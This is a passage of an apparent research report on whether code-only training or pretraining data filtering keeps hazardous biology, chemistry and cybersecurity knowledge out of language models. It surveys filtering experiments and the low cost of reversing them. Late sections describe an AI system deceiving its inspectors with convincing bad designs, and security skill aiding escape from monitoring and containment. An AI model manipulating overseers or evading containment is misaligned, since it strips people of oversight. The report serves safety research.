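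InCoder's 17% is the only figure here that is relevant to leakage. InCoder solved some problems in general chemistry, thermodynamics and spectroscopy, so it probably learned a few formulas or constants from its training data. It did best in statistics, which involves the least chemistry. In some of the other problems, the comment and the input names may have revealed most of the method.

The gap between 17% and 72% can't be attributed simply to leaving out web text. InCoder has 6 billion parameters, probably far fewer than code-davinci-002, and White and colleagues note that accuracy on such tests rises strongly with size. The other models had five attempts at each problem, but InCoder had only one because the researchers' hardware ran out of memory. The researchers also tried out and adjusted the problems on code-davinci-002. Each topic has so few problems that one more correct answer would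 raise its score by at least 10 points.

Prompting made a large difference here too, with about 30 percentage points of the accuracy coming from lines that the researchers added above the problem, such as commands that load a chemistry library. When the models were set to give more random output, even a copyright notice helped, probably because such notices tend to appear on well-made code. A line crediting the program to an expert helped slightly less. White and colleagues regard all their scores as lower bounds on the models' knowledge.

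Some of the failures had little to do with knowledge of chemistry. In molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move, many errors came from misusing a software library, for example by misjudging how many values one of its functions returns. In other cases, the model knew the name of a method but not when the method is useful. When a prompt asked code-davinci-002 for a "highly accurate" calculation, it frequently chose a relativistic method, whatever property it had to calculate. The researchers think it had memorised an association between "relativistic" and "accurate".

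The ten topics do not include medicine, and the closest is biochemistry. Judging by the titles in White and colleagues' supplement, the biochemistry problems cover textbook material such as aligning sequences and the polarity of amino acids. InCoder solved none of them. There were so few problems that a model that knew a little biochemistry could easily have failed them all, and the result does not show whether InCoder had learned which drugs interact.

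In the same supplement, White and colleagues report giving InstructGPT, a text model from OpenAI, the structures of 100 molecules in a standard written notation and asking for their chemical names. It got none right, and neither changing the prompt nor switching to code-davinci-002 helped. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) found that newer general models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, could name 29% to 44% of the molecules in a similar test. They accepted any valid name, which made their test somewhat easier.

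Most of that improvement probably came from better models. But Runcie and colleagues also tested a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their 816 chemistry questions with different amounts of reasoning. Its accuracy rose with more reasoning until it levelled off at the highest settings. The model's parameters stayed the same, so the runs with less reasoning had understated what it could do. The code models of 2022 and 2023 were not trained to reason this way, so tests from that period may have missed knowledge that such reasoning would bring out.

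### What code models repeat from their training data

In memorisation studies, researchers instead give the model the beginning of a passage it probably saw in training and check whether it can reproduce the rest. This method needs no quiz questions and can show which kinds of material a model retains.

Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, built a test from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub. They selected 1,000 stretches of 150 tokens for which a CodeGen model with about 2 billion parameters could reproduce the last 50 tokens from the first 100. Then they gave a range of models only the middle 50 tokens of each stretch and counted a success when the model produced the last 50 exactly.

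The largest model, CodeGen-Mono with 16 billion parameters, reproduced 47% of the passages. This does not mean that it memorised 47% of its training data. The researchers had chosen widely copied files and kept only passages that a smaller model of the same family could repeat. The differences between kinds of passage are more informative:

| Kind of passage | Number in the test | CodeGen-Mono, 350M | CodeGen-Mono, 16B | CodeParrot, 1.5B |
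|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program logic | 679 | 6% | 44% | 31% |
| Tests of programs | 87 | 2% | 43% | 31% |
| Dictionaries and other stored data | 135 | 38% | 69% | 32% |
| Documentation | 86 | 3% | 44% | 30% |
| Licences | 13 | 15% | 54% | 62% |

Documentation and licences, the categories that are mostly human language, make up 99 of the 1,000 passages and about a tenth of what the largest model reproduced. The real share of human language is higher because the researchers put each passage in a single category, so a comment inside a function counts as program logic.

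Both CodeGen models repeated stored data more often than any other kind of passage. The smaller model reproduced 38% of these passages but only 6% of the program logic. A Python dictionary is a list of paired items, like the fasting times in the hospital script, and tables of drugs or chemicals often take this form. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that a model can't work out such data from general rules and must memorise it. If that is right, facts in short tables are the most likely to leak, and cleaning often leaves these tables in a code corpus.

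All the CodeGen-Mono models were initialised from models trained on text, but CodeParrot's training history is less clear. Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe it as a further-trained version of OpenAI's text model GPT-2, while *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* lists it as trained only on code from GitHub. CodeParrot reproduced 26 of the 86 documentation passages with only 1.5 billion parameters. If it did train only on code, this result is the best evidence in this study that a code-only model can memorise documentation word for word.

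The study also measured how much web text a text-initialised model retains. The researchers tested CodeGen on passages from the Pile, the text collection it trained on first. Before further training on code, the 16-billion-parameter version reproduced 78% of the passages. This fell to 35% after training on several programming languages. The model still reproduced 22% after further training on Python, though by then it had trained on nothing but code for a long period. It may have lost only the exact wording of some passages.

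A model can also reproduce what a program does without repeating its text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested StarCoder and three other models on functions from the models' training data. For each dataset, they looked for 5,000 functions with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules. They gave the model the opening line of a function and some of the code before it, then had an AI agent run the original and the model's version on the same inputs.

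A function counted as memorised in this sense if the outputs matched in at least 80% of cases, the wording was clearly different, and an earlier version of the model could not do the same. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions qualified, depending on the model and the data. Comparing the text would have missed over 90% of the functions that the agent's runs identified. For StarCoder, the earlier version was StarCoderBase, which had already trained on much the same Python files, so the count leaves out anything StarCoderBase had learned from them.

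These percentages are small, but the result matters for medical and chemical rules, which often take this form in a program. A model might never write "Stop warfarin 5 days before surgery" but still write a booking function that rejects anyone who took warfarin in the past five days, and a search of its output for medical sentences would miss the rule.

### Hazardous knowledge

Tests of harmful answers measure willingness as well as knowledge. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) studies how harmful ready-made models are when people use them for programming, and treats this as a matter of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human values. That approach suits a company choosing a coding assistant but is less helpful for measuring leakage, because a model that refuses to explain an attack may have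 learned how to carry it out, and one that agrees may produce instructions that don't work. Base models aren't trained to refuse, so their failures more often reflect ignorance or a bad prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex in 2021 and concluded that it did not make malicious software materially easier to develop. Their conclusion applied to the Codex models of the time, and they expected more powerful ones to need further study. Codex was also initialised from a model trained on text. The finding concerns computer attacks, a subject that code naturally covers, and gives no information about biology or chemistry.

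No developer or research group appears to have published a WMDP score for a code model trained from scratch. This is the main missing measurement, and scores from text-initialised models can't replace it. The test would take little effort, since it needs only released models and a public set of questions.

StarCoderBase is the natural model to start with. Besides being large and well documented, it came out the year before WMDP, so it can't have seen the questions. It would need several models for comparison:

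| Model | Parameters (billions) | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 13 | How much a general model of similar size knows |
| StarCoderPlus | 15.5 | How much further training on text adds to a StarCoder model |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3, 6.7 and 33 | Whether the score rises with size when the data stay the same |

StarCoderPlus is especially useful because, according to *Lemur* (2023), it is similar to StarCoder except that its further training used web text and Wikipedia as well as code. It also has the same number of parameters as StarCoderBase, which removes one of the main problems in comparing a code model with LLaMA. If LLaMA-13B and StarCoderPlus both scored near 25%, the questions would be too hard for models of this size, and a low score for StarCoderBase would be uninformative.

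The biology, chemistry and cybersecurity scores should be reported separately, each corrected for guessing. If StarCoderBase knew as large a share of the 408 chemistry questions as it does of MMLU, it would score about 34%, well above the 21% to 29% that guessing usually produces. A model that knew only one answer in twenty would score about 29%, and researchers could not reliably tell it from a guesser. From the chemistry questions alone, they could therefore rule out substantial knowledge but not a small amount. It would also help to run the test with only the four options showing, because any score above 25% would then come from clues in their wording.

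A low score might only reflect a poor prompt, so the researchers should try several forms of elicitation. They could compare the probabilities each model assigns to the full answers as well as to the answer letters, present the questions as entries in a quiz program, and train each model briefly on harmless multiple-choice questions. They should use the prompt that suits each model best, and could choose it using the ordinary biology and chemistry questions in MMLU to avoid picking one that does well on WMDP by chance.

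If StarCoderBase scored at chance and the general model scored well above it, that would be good evidence that even a loose code-only corpus teaches a model of that size little of this material. A strict corpus would presumably teach even less. If StarCoderBase scored higher, researchers could investigate where the knowledge came from, which is unusual, because Li and colleagues published a search index of its training files. For each question the model answered correctly under every form of prompt, a researcher could check whether the fact appeared in a program, a manual or a GitHub discussion. Facts that appeared only in manuals or discussions would not be in a strict code-only corpus.

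## What data-filtering experiments show about removing the rest

Code-only training is a crude form of data filtering that discards nearly all ordinary text. Several research teams have tried more selective filters, which remove one subject from the pretraining data. Because no filter catches everything, these experiments show how much a model still learns about a subject from the little text about it that remains.

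Two of the filtering teams also trained models without a filter, and these scored above chance on questions about hazardous knowledge. A lower score with a filter is therefore evidence that filtering reduced that knowledge, a comparison that the work on code lacks.

### Keywords first, then a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a series of models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some not. They wanted to remove the kind of biology that WMDP tests. Their filter works in three steps:

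1. A language model read 15,231 research papers on the unwanted subjects and listed their technical terms. It then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk, and the team dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers. That left 6,178 terms.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. It approved any document that contained fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
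3. A classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the remaining documents in chunks. If any chunk scored above a low threshold, the program removed the whole document.

The strict version of the filter skipped the third step and removed every document with two or more of the terms. These made up 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase, which included more scientific text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase only and removed 5% of the documents there. Even running the classifier in both phases would have added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

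On a test set, the keyword search caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The team accepted this because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

| Accuracy (%) | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
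| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

Chance is 25% in every row. The second row leaves out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the third row, the researchers had the model rate each possible answer separately so it could not compare them.

After correction for guessing, the strict filter cut the score on all questions by a little under half, from 37% to 20%. With the options hidden, the score fell from 15% to zero. The third row is probably the better guide to what the filtered models had learned, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test. A code model could therefore score well above 25% on the biology questions without knowing any biology, so anyone who tests StarCoderBase on WMDP should use the harder versions as well.

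O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored low only because they were unused to multiple-choice tests. They trained one of the models further on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, with the unwanted biology removed, and its score rose by only two points. Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The strict filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points, and scores on everyday reasoning stayed about the same.

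The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the research papers that the filter was meant to exclude. The filtered models resisted relearning for more than ten times as long as models whose unwanted knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the suppression in the other models.

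Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. A code model could probably also use a paper pasted into its prompt, since StarCoderBase answered questions about a passage nearly as well as LLaMA-13B. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text, reduced the filtered models' scores on this test. It failed when the researchers both supplied the abstracts and trained the models further.

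None of the training data came from code repositories. The main phase used 500 billion tokens of web pages, and the final phase added research papers, Wikipedia, instruction data and 1.4 billion tokens from StackExchange. StackExchange is the closest of these to code, and the filter seems to have worked badly on it, since O'Brien and colleagues judged that most of the StackExchange documents it removed were false positives. One of the two removed documents they print is a question about protecting .NET programs from reverse engineering. It contains no biology, but both the keyword search and the classifier flagged it.

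### A good classifier and a modest effect

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless examples and used these to compare several classifiers by F1 score. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

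The team filtered the corpus with a small fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model working from written instructions, scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. Filtering reduced the trained model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

The filter did not significantly reduce the model's general knowledge or its ability to predict prose and code. The code result is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter a programming model's data, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the programs the model wrote worked.

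A classifier's accuracy on test documents was a poor guide to how well it worked as a filter. When the team added the more accurate Claude classifier as a second step, the score on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones used for testing. If a classifier can lose its advantage when it moves from one kind of prose to another, its accuracy on prose is very weak evidence of how it would perform on Java files.

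### Removing single words

Deleting a whole document is wasteful when only one sentence is the problem. For example, a useful 500-line program may have a single comment about drug doses. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested removing individual tokens instead. They used educational web pages, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

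To find examples of medical tokens, they first used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and selected about 600 that respond to medical language. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The second criterion let them label a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than only the last word. They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict these labels and ran it over the full dataset.

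The researchers tried two ways of filtering a flagged token. In the first, the model still reads the token but doesn't learn to predict it. In the second, a blank marker replaces the token, so the model neither sees it nor learns to predict it. The second method was more effective. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power.

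Language models improve slowly with more training, so a moderate difference in how well two models predict text can correspond to a huge difference in computing power. A 7,000-fold loss of efficiency therefore does not mean that the filtered model knew a 7,000th as much medicine. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. They also gave far fewer correct answers to common health questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their scores outside medicine and biology did not noticeably fall.

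Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. This is somewhat reassuring, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. They note that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

Rathi and Radford also randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold and removing more text, but this made performance on everything else somewhat worse, though less so in larger models.

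Token filtering looks well suited to code because it could, for example, blank out the message about stopping warfarin in the hospital script from the start of this report and leave the booking function in place. But this experiment trained only on prose, and blanks can damage a program more than a paragraph. If the classifier removes the drug names but not the code that looks them up, the model learns from a program that no longer makes sense. The first method avoids this because the hidden names stay in the model's context, but it removes less medical ability.

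### Modules that developers can delete

Developers who filter a subject out of their data also lose the legitimate uses of that knowledge. A company that wants one model for the public and another for vaccine researchers has to train twice. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper alternative called GRAM, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

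GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology, to every layer of the model. Training on general text updates the model's shared parameters as usual. Training on text labelled as virology always updates the virology module, but updates the shared parameters only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so virology knowledge collects in the module. After training, a developer can delete the module to remove most of that knowledge, or keep it for approved users. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, each with a different set of modules kept.

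The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. Training this one model took a fifth of the compute needed to train five separately filtered models. Deletion was also about as resistant as filtering to being undone by a small amount of further training.

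This is the only one of these text experiments known to have included code from repositories. About 15% of the training data, or 2.4 billion tokens, was code from The Stack in languages other than Lisp. But the researchers labelled each source as a whole and did not search the code for virology, so a Python file containing facts about viruses would have counted as general data and trained the shared parameters. The Lisp result shows that GRAM can isolate a programming language, which is much easier to identify than a subject.

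GRAM's biggest advantage over filtering came when labels were missing. In one test, the researchers hid the labels on half the data. An ordinary filter has to keep the unlabelled text, and the model learns from it. GRAM also trains on that text, but with all the modules switched on. Once labelled examples have made a module specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text as well.

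The filtered model predicted the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. The figure for GRAM was 60%, so GRAM had removed more of the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found the same advantage for a related method in an experiment that hid no labels. Documents not labelled as biology could still contain some biology, and confining the knowledge to removable parameters worked better than either a weak or a strict filter.

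That could be useful for code, where nobody is likely to label every comment and table by subject. GRAM would still need enough correctly labelled examples to get the modules started. It is also at an early stage. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company does not use it in any Claude models, and that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

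### Models trained on proteins and DNA

Like code models, protein and DNA models train on a narrow kind of data. They learn from sequences of letters that represent biological molecules. Some developers leave out sequences from certain viruses for safety.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As with text models, the largest ones lost the most. But further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, for at most about $80 of computing.

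Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap and consider obtaining the text the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, examines Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded some viruses from its training data. Brief further training restored some of the missing ability. Even before that training, the model's internal activity contained useful information about the excluded viruses. This second finding is less certain because the researchers compared Evo 2 with a different unfiltered model, not with an unfiltered version of Evo 2. The abilities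 were also weak. On one task, the model's predictions correlated with the true results at only about 0.2.

These models could regain or keep a filtered ability partly because living things are related, so what a model learns from one family of proteins partly applies to others. Much of the knowledge in code doesn't carry over like this. For example, a model can't learn the antidote to heparin from code for web servers. General methods do carry over, and a model trained on a lot of software for analysing DNA would learn more easily from biology papers later.

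### Is ten million tokens enough to learn from?

Suppose a code corpus has a trillion tokens, 0.01% of which are biology text, and a developer applies a filter that catches 90% of that text.

biology text in the corpus = 0.0001 × 1 trillion = 100 million tokens

biology text after filtering = 0.1 × 100 million = 10 million tokens

Ten million tokens is only 0.001% of the corpus, but it is about a hundred books' worth of text. If the developer trained on the corpus four times, as StarCoder's developers did with theirs, the model would be trained on 40 million tokens of biology.

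The GRAM experiment with missing labels involves almost the same amount. The model had 400 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. Each removable subject had about 20 million tokens, so hiding half of the labels left about 10 million in the filtered data. With those tokens, the model learned to predict the subject as well as the unfiltered model did after 85% of its training.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests the opposite. The paper does not report how much unwanted text the strict filter missed, but we can make a rough estimate. In a much looser version of the filter, the classifier scored 0.94% of the main-phase documents above 0.5. If those documents were of average length, they contained nearly 5 billion tokens. A keyword search that caught 98% of such material would have missed roughly 100 million tokens. Yet the model trained on the remaining data did no better than chance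 when the answer options were hidden.

| Experiment | Unwanted text in the training data (tokens) | Share of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues, half the labels missing | About 10 million per subject | 0.12% | Filter removed little of the ability to predict the subject |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strict filter | Perhaps 100 million | 0.02% | Chance score with options hidden |
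| Invented code corpus | 10 million | 0.001% | Unknown |

The estimate for *Deep Ignorance* could be much too high or much too low. The 98% comes from a test set of mostly research papers, and the search probably missed more on ordinary web pages. But some of the documents the classifier flagged were surely harmless.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different measures and left different text in the training data. Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text, which improves as soon as it picks up a subject's vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested for particular facts. Hiding labels at random leaves a representative sample of documents on the subject, including the most informative ones, whereas a keyword filter leaves those with the fewest technical terms, which probably teach the least.

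A text model can learn more from 10 million tokens of biology than a code-only model trained on the invented corpus could, because the text model has also been trained on billions of tokens of ordinary English and a good deal of harmless science. The code-only model would have much less background for interpreting a comment about cell cultures. However, a model trained on a trillion tokens would probably have many more parameters than the one in the GRAM test, and larger models are better at memorizing facts that appear only a few times in their training data.

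The content of the tokens matters more than their number. Ten million tokens of software for translating DNA into proteins would teach a model the genetic code but almost nothing hazardous, while a page of correct instructions for something dangerous takes up less than a thousand tokens. These experiments suggest that 10 million tokens is enough for a model to learn how people write about a subject and to remember facts that come up often. They give little reason to expect that a model would gain a working knowledge of hazardous biology from that amount, but they can't rule out that it learned a particular dangerous fact.

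### Why code is harder to filter

Filtering code is easier than auditing it in one respect, because a filter can be useful despite many false alarms. In the invented corpus, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text would throw away 10 billion tokens to remove 90 million tokens of biology, but the developer would still have 99% of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues discarded more than 8% of their documents with little effect on general ability.

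However, the losses would be uneven. A random sample of 100 blocked terms from *Deep Ignorance* includes "bioinformatics", "breakpoint prediction" and "nucleotide substitution model". The documentation for a harmless program that draws evolutionary trees could easily contain two such terms, and the strict filter would then remove the program. Programmers who work in biology would probably notice the losses first.

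The same search would also miss many terms, because programmers join words and abbreviate the names of diseases and chemicals to a few letters. A plain search for "viral assembly" finds neither `viral_assembly` nor `viralAssembly`. Developers could split joined words before searching, but they would have to guess the abbreviations. Rathi and Radford built their classifier to read the text on both sides of each token, partly because words such as "virus" also have a meaning in computing.

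Classifiers have learned to recognize dangerous subjects from prose. O'Brien and colleagues worried that their classifier's training data contained too many research papers, so they had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles. They could add code in the same way, by having a model turn a paper's findings into a data table, a set of comments or a function. For a first test, they could plant harmless invented facts in ordinary programs in each of these forms and see which forms the filter catches. They could then train a model on the programs the filter misses and ask it questions to see which of the planted facts it learned.

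Tables are likely to be a weak point for filters. The column headings may be at the top of a file and the relevant row thousands of lines below, so a classifier that processes the file in chunks could get a list of numbers with no indication of what they measure. Sometimes the names are in one file and the values in another. Neither file looks suspicious alone, but a model trained on both might connect them.

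Facts in program logic are even harder to filter out. In the hospital script, the five-day rule for warfarin appears in an error message, where a medical classifier has a good chance of finding it. Another programmer might write the rule as a comparison between two dates, with the number 5 in a settings file and a drug code in place of the name. The classifier would then have no sentence about medicine to flag. The model could still learn the rule, since Meeus and colleagues found that code models sometimes reproduce what a function does without repeating its text.

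## Whether training on code alone would make a model safer

A developer who trains a model on code alone, with no further filter, is betting that programmers seldom write down anything dangerous. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Code contains little of the knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm.
2. A model can't use knowledge that it never learned.
3. A model that knows only code is still useful for programming.
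4. Users can't easily restore the missing knowledge.

If all four were true, a company could sell a good programming assistant that was no help to a poisoner. Nobody appears to have published this argument in full for code. The general idea is domain restriction, limiting a model's training data to one field in the hope that it will lack knowledge and skills outside it. Researchers have proposed several forms of it, mostly to prevent a different kind of harm.

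### Misuse and manipulation

Some researchers worry less about people misusing a model than about an advanced model that pursues the wrong goals and understands people well enough to deceive them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Garrabrant and Kumar (2019) imagine an AI system that designs a city's public transport. Engineers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the system knows only about transport, the designs are probably as good as they look, but if it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found designs that impress the engineers without being good.

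To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose half of the designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

share of approved designs that are good = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

Now suppose the system has learned to make bad designs convincing, so that inspectors approve 60% of them.

share of approved designs that are good = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%

Garrabrant and Kumar add that a system with an accurate model of human psychology would need only a small change to become one that manipulates people. They want more research on systems without such a model, though they don't consider their arguments decisive.

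Evan Hubinger's 2020 "STEM AI" proposal has the same aim. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that its reasoning covers nothing else. A model with little information about people should be less able to deceive them. But the proposal offers no protection against misuse. Hubinger's examples of useful work include protein folding and nanotechnology, so the model would be strong in some of the sciences that a weapons filter is meant to remove.

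Another proposal addresses both dangers by translating a large scientific corpus into Sumerian and training a science model on the result. Sumerian died out thousands of years ago, and probably fewer than 1,000 experts understand it. A weaker model would translate the science model's output into English only if it concerned medical research. The science model could learn a great deal about weapons but would have no direct way to convey it to anyone. The authors offer the scheme as an idea to consider and don't vouch for it.

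Code-only training is mainly a defence against misuse. It does much less to keep a model ignorant of people, because people write code for each other, mostly with English comments. StarCoder learned enough about people to act as a helpful assistant and to repeat stereotypes, though some of that knowledge may have come from GitHub discussions, which a strict corpus would leave out. But even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them, as Garrabrant and Kumar point out, and a hospital booking system contains far more.

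### Code is itself a hazardous field

Code contains dangerous knowledge about computer attacks. To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to recognise it and understand what an attacker could do with it, and the same understanding helps the attacker. Code may contain little dangerous knowledge about biology and chemistry, although nobody has measured this properly.

Anthropic's 2026 models give some idea of how far coding and cybersecurity skills can be separated. ITPro reported that, while training Claude Opus 4.7, the company experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity ability. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic held back training focused on cybersecurity, but the model's performance in that area still rose, according to Quartz (2026). In tests on open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, a model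 that Anthropic offers only to vetted groups. Opus 5 turned the flaws into working attacks in 4 of the challenges, and Mythos 5 did so in 13. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cybersecurity skill to general improvement.

Finding flaws therefore seems to come with being good at programming. The gap between 4 and 13 is more encouraging, because a flaw is far more dangerous once someone has written a working attack. A general difference in ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as close in intelligence to Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Refusals might explain some of it, because SecurityWeek notes that Opus 5 blocks requests to write attacks. But Opus 5 is a general model, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a developer removed attack techniques from a code corpus before pretraining.

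Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on filtering biology, wants to know how much offensive security knowledge a developer can filter out without damaging ordinary software engineering. He thinks this may be difficult, but he used to think the same about biology. He is as concerned about the models themselves as about criminals. Many proposed measures for containing an untrustworthy AI, such as monitoring it and restricting its access to other machines, depend on computer security, so a model trained only on code would be best at the subject most useful for escaping. In the same online discussion, another participant wished for the opposite of code-only training, a model with all programming data removed.

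Roland and colleagues have since removed much of a small model's cybersecurity knowledge by deleting a module. But no one appears to have published a test of whether a coding model still writes secure software after attack techniques are filtered out of its pretraining data. Until someone does, a developer who chooses code-only training has to accept that it offers no protection against computer attacks.

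### Working out what the data leaves out

A model may be able to infer a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about five cities identified only by code numbers. One statement gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. The training data included about 5,000 such statements for each city. When the researchers asked which city a number stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. City 50337 was Paris, and the model could also answer questions about what people eat there. It answered without writing out any reasoning and without any of the distances in the prompt.

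Four of the five tasks are directly relevant to code, because the researchers formatted most of the training examples as Python or as plain inputs and outputs. In one task, the model saw only the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6. Afterwards, it could often write out the function's definition (in this case, divide by three and round down). Software projects contain many similar examples, because programmers write tests that list inputs and expected results. If a filter removed the file with a dosing formula but left its tests, a model might infer the formula from the tests.

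The ability was unreliable, though. The model struggled with more complicated functions, and when it had to apply one hidden function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that time were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that a dangerous subject would require.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so newer models may be more of a concern. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers taught models facts about invented chatbots and separately showed them examples of chatbot behaviour. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had produced the examples, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. Models can also draw conclusions about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned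 on insecure code could state that its code was insecure.

All of these models had already been trained on a large part of the web. GPT-3.5 could identify Paris because it had learned roughly where Sydney and other cities are. A code-only model would have some of this background, since time-zone files list the coordinates of major cities, but it would have much less background for interpreting a hint about a disease or a chemical reaction. Many practical details are also laboratory measurements. A model can infer a rule from a hundred examples of its use, but it may not be able to work out a measurement by reasoning alone if the corpus contains no trace of it. Inference from hints is therefore a stronger objection to a narrow filter, which leaves most of a subject's background in the data, than to code-only training.

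### Looking it up

Search tools are a bigger problem. O'Brien and colleagues warn that these tools can give a filtered model dangerous information, and a code-only model could also use as much of it as it understood. Programmers now expect their assistants to read documentation, install packages and search for error messages, so cutting off web access would make the assistant less useful.

This was one reason Anthropic decided not to depend on filtering to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. According to a member of its safeguards staff, removing only the most specific weapons material had a fairly small effect, and removing enough to make a difference would probably have meant losing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. Models also increasingly do their own research instead of relying on memory. O'Brien replied that the explanation left out important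 details, such as how carefully the team had filtered the data, whether it had replaced the missing text with harmless biology, and whether the tests were multiple-choice or practical.

A model's lack of harmful knowledge still offers some protection when the model can search. A person who knows no chemistry can find a chemistry paper but may not know whether to trust it or notice a missing step, and the same is presumably true of a model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also monitor what it looks up. But the protection from ignorance weakens as models get better at reading unfamiliar material, and monitoring works just as well on a model with ordinary training.

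### What a programmer has to know

Suppose a nurse asks a model to change the hospital script from the start of this report so that it flags every patient on blood thinners before surgery. The script's stock table labels warfarin and heparin as anticoagulants, so the model has to know that "blood thinner" means the same thing. If the ward also stocks apixaban and nobody has labelled it, the model has to know that apixaban is an anticoagulant too. A model that doesn't know these things will write a program that runs without errors but misses some of the patients, so its ignorance puts them in danger.

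Garrabrant and Kumar raise the same difficulty for any system that doesn't model people. Someone has to turn a vague wish into an exact task, and people usually leave out things they care about because they consider them obvious. A system that models people can often fill in the gaps. If the system can't, the user has to write a complete specification, which is much of the work of programming. Developers' choices also suggest that general text helps code models, since most of the strong ones of recent years were trained on it first or had a lot of it in their training data.

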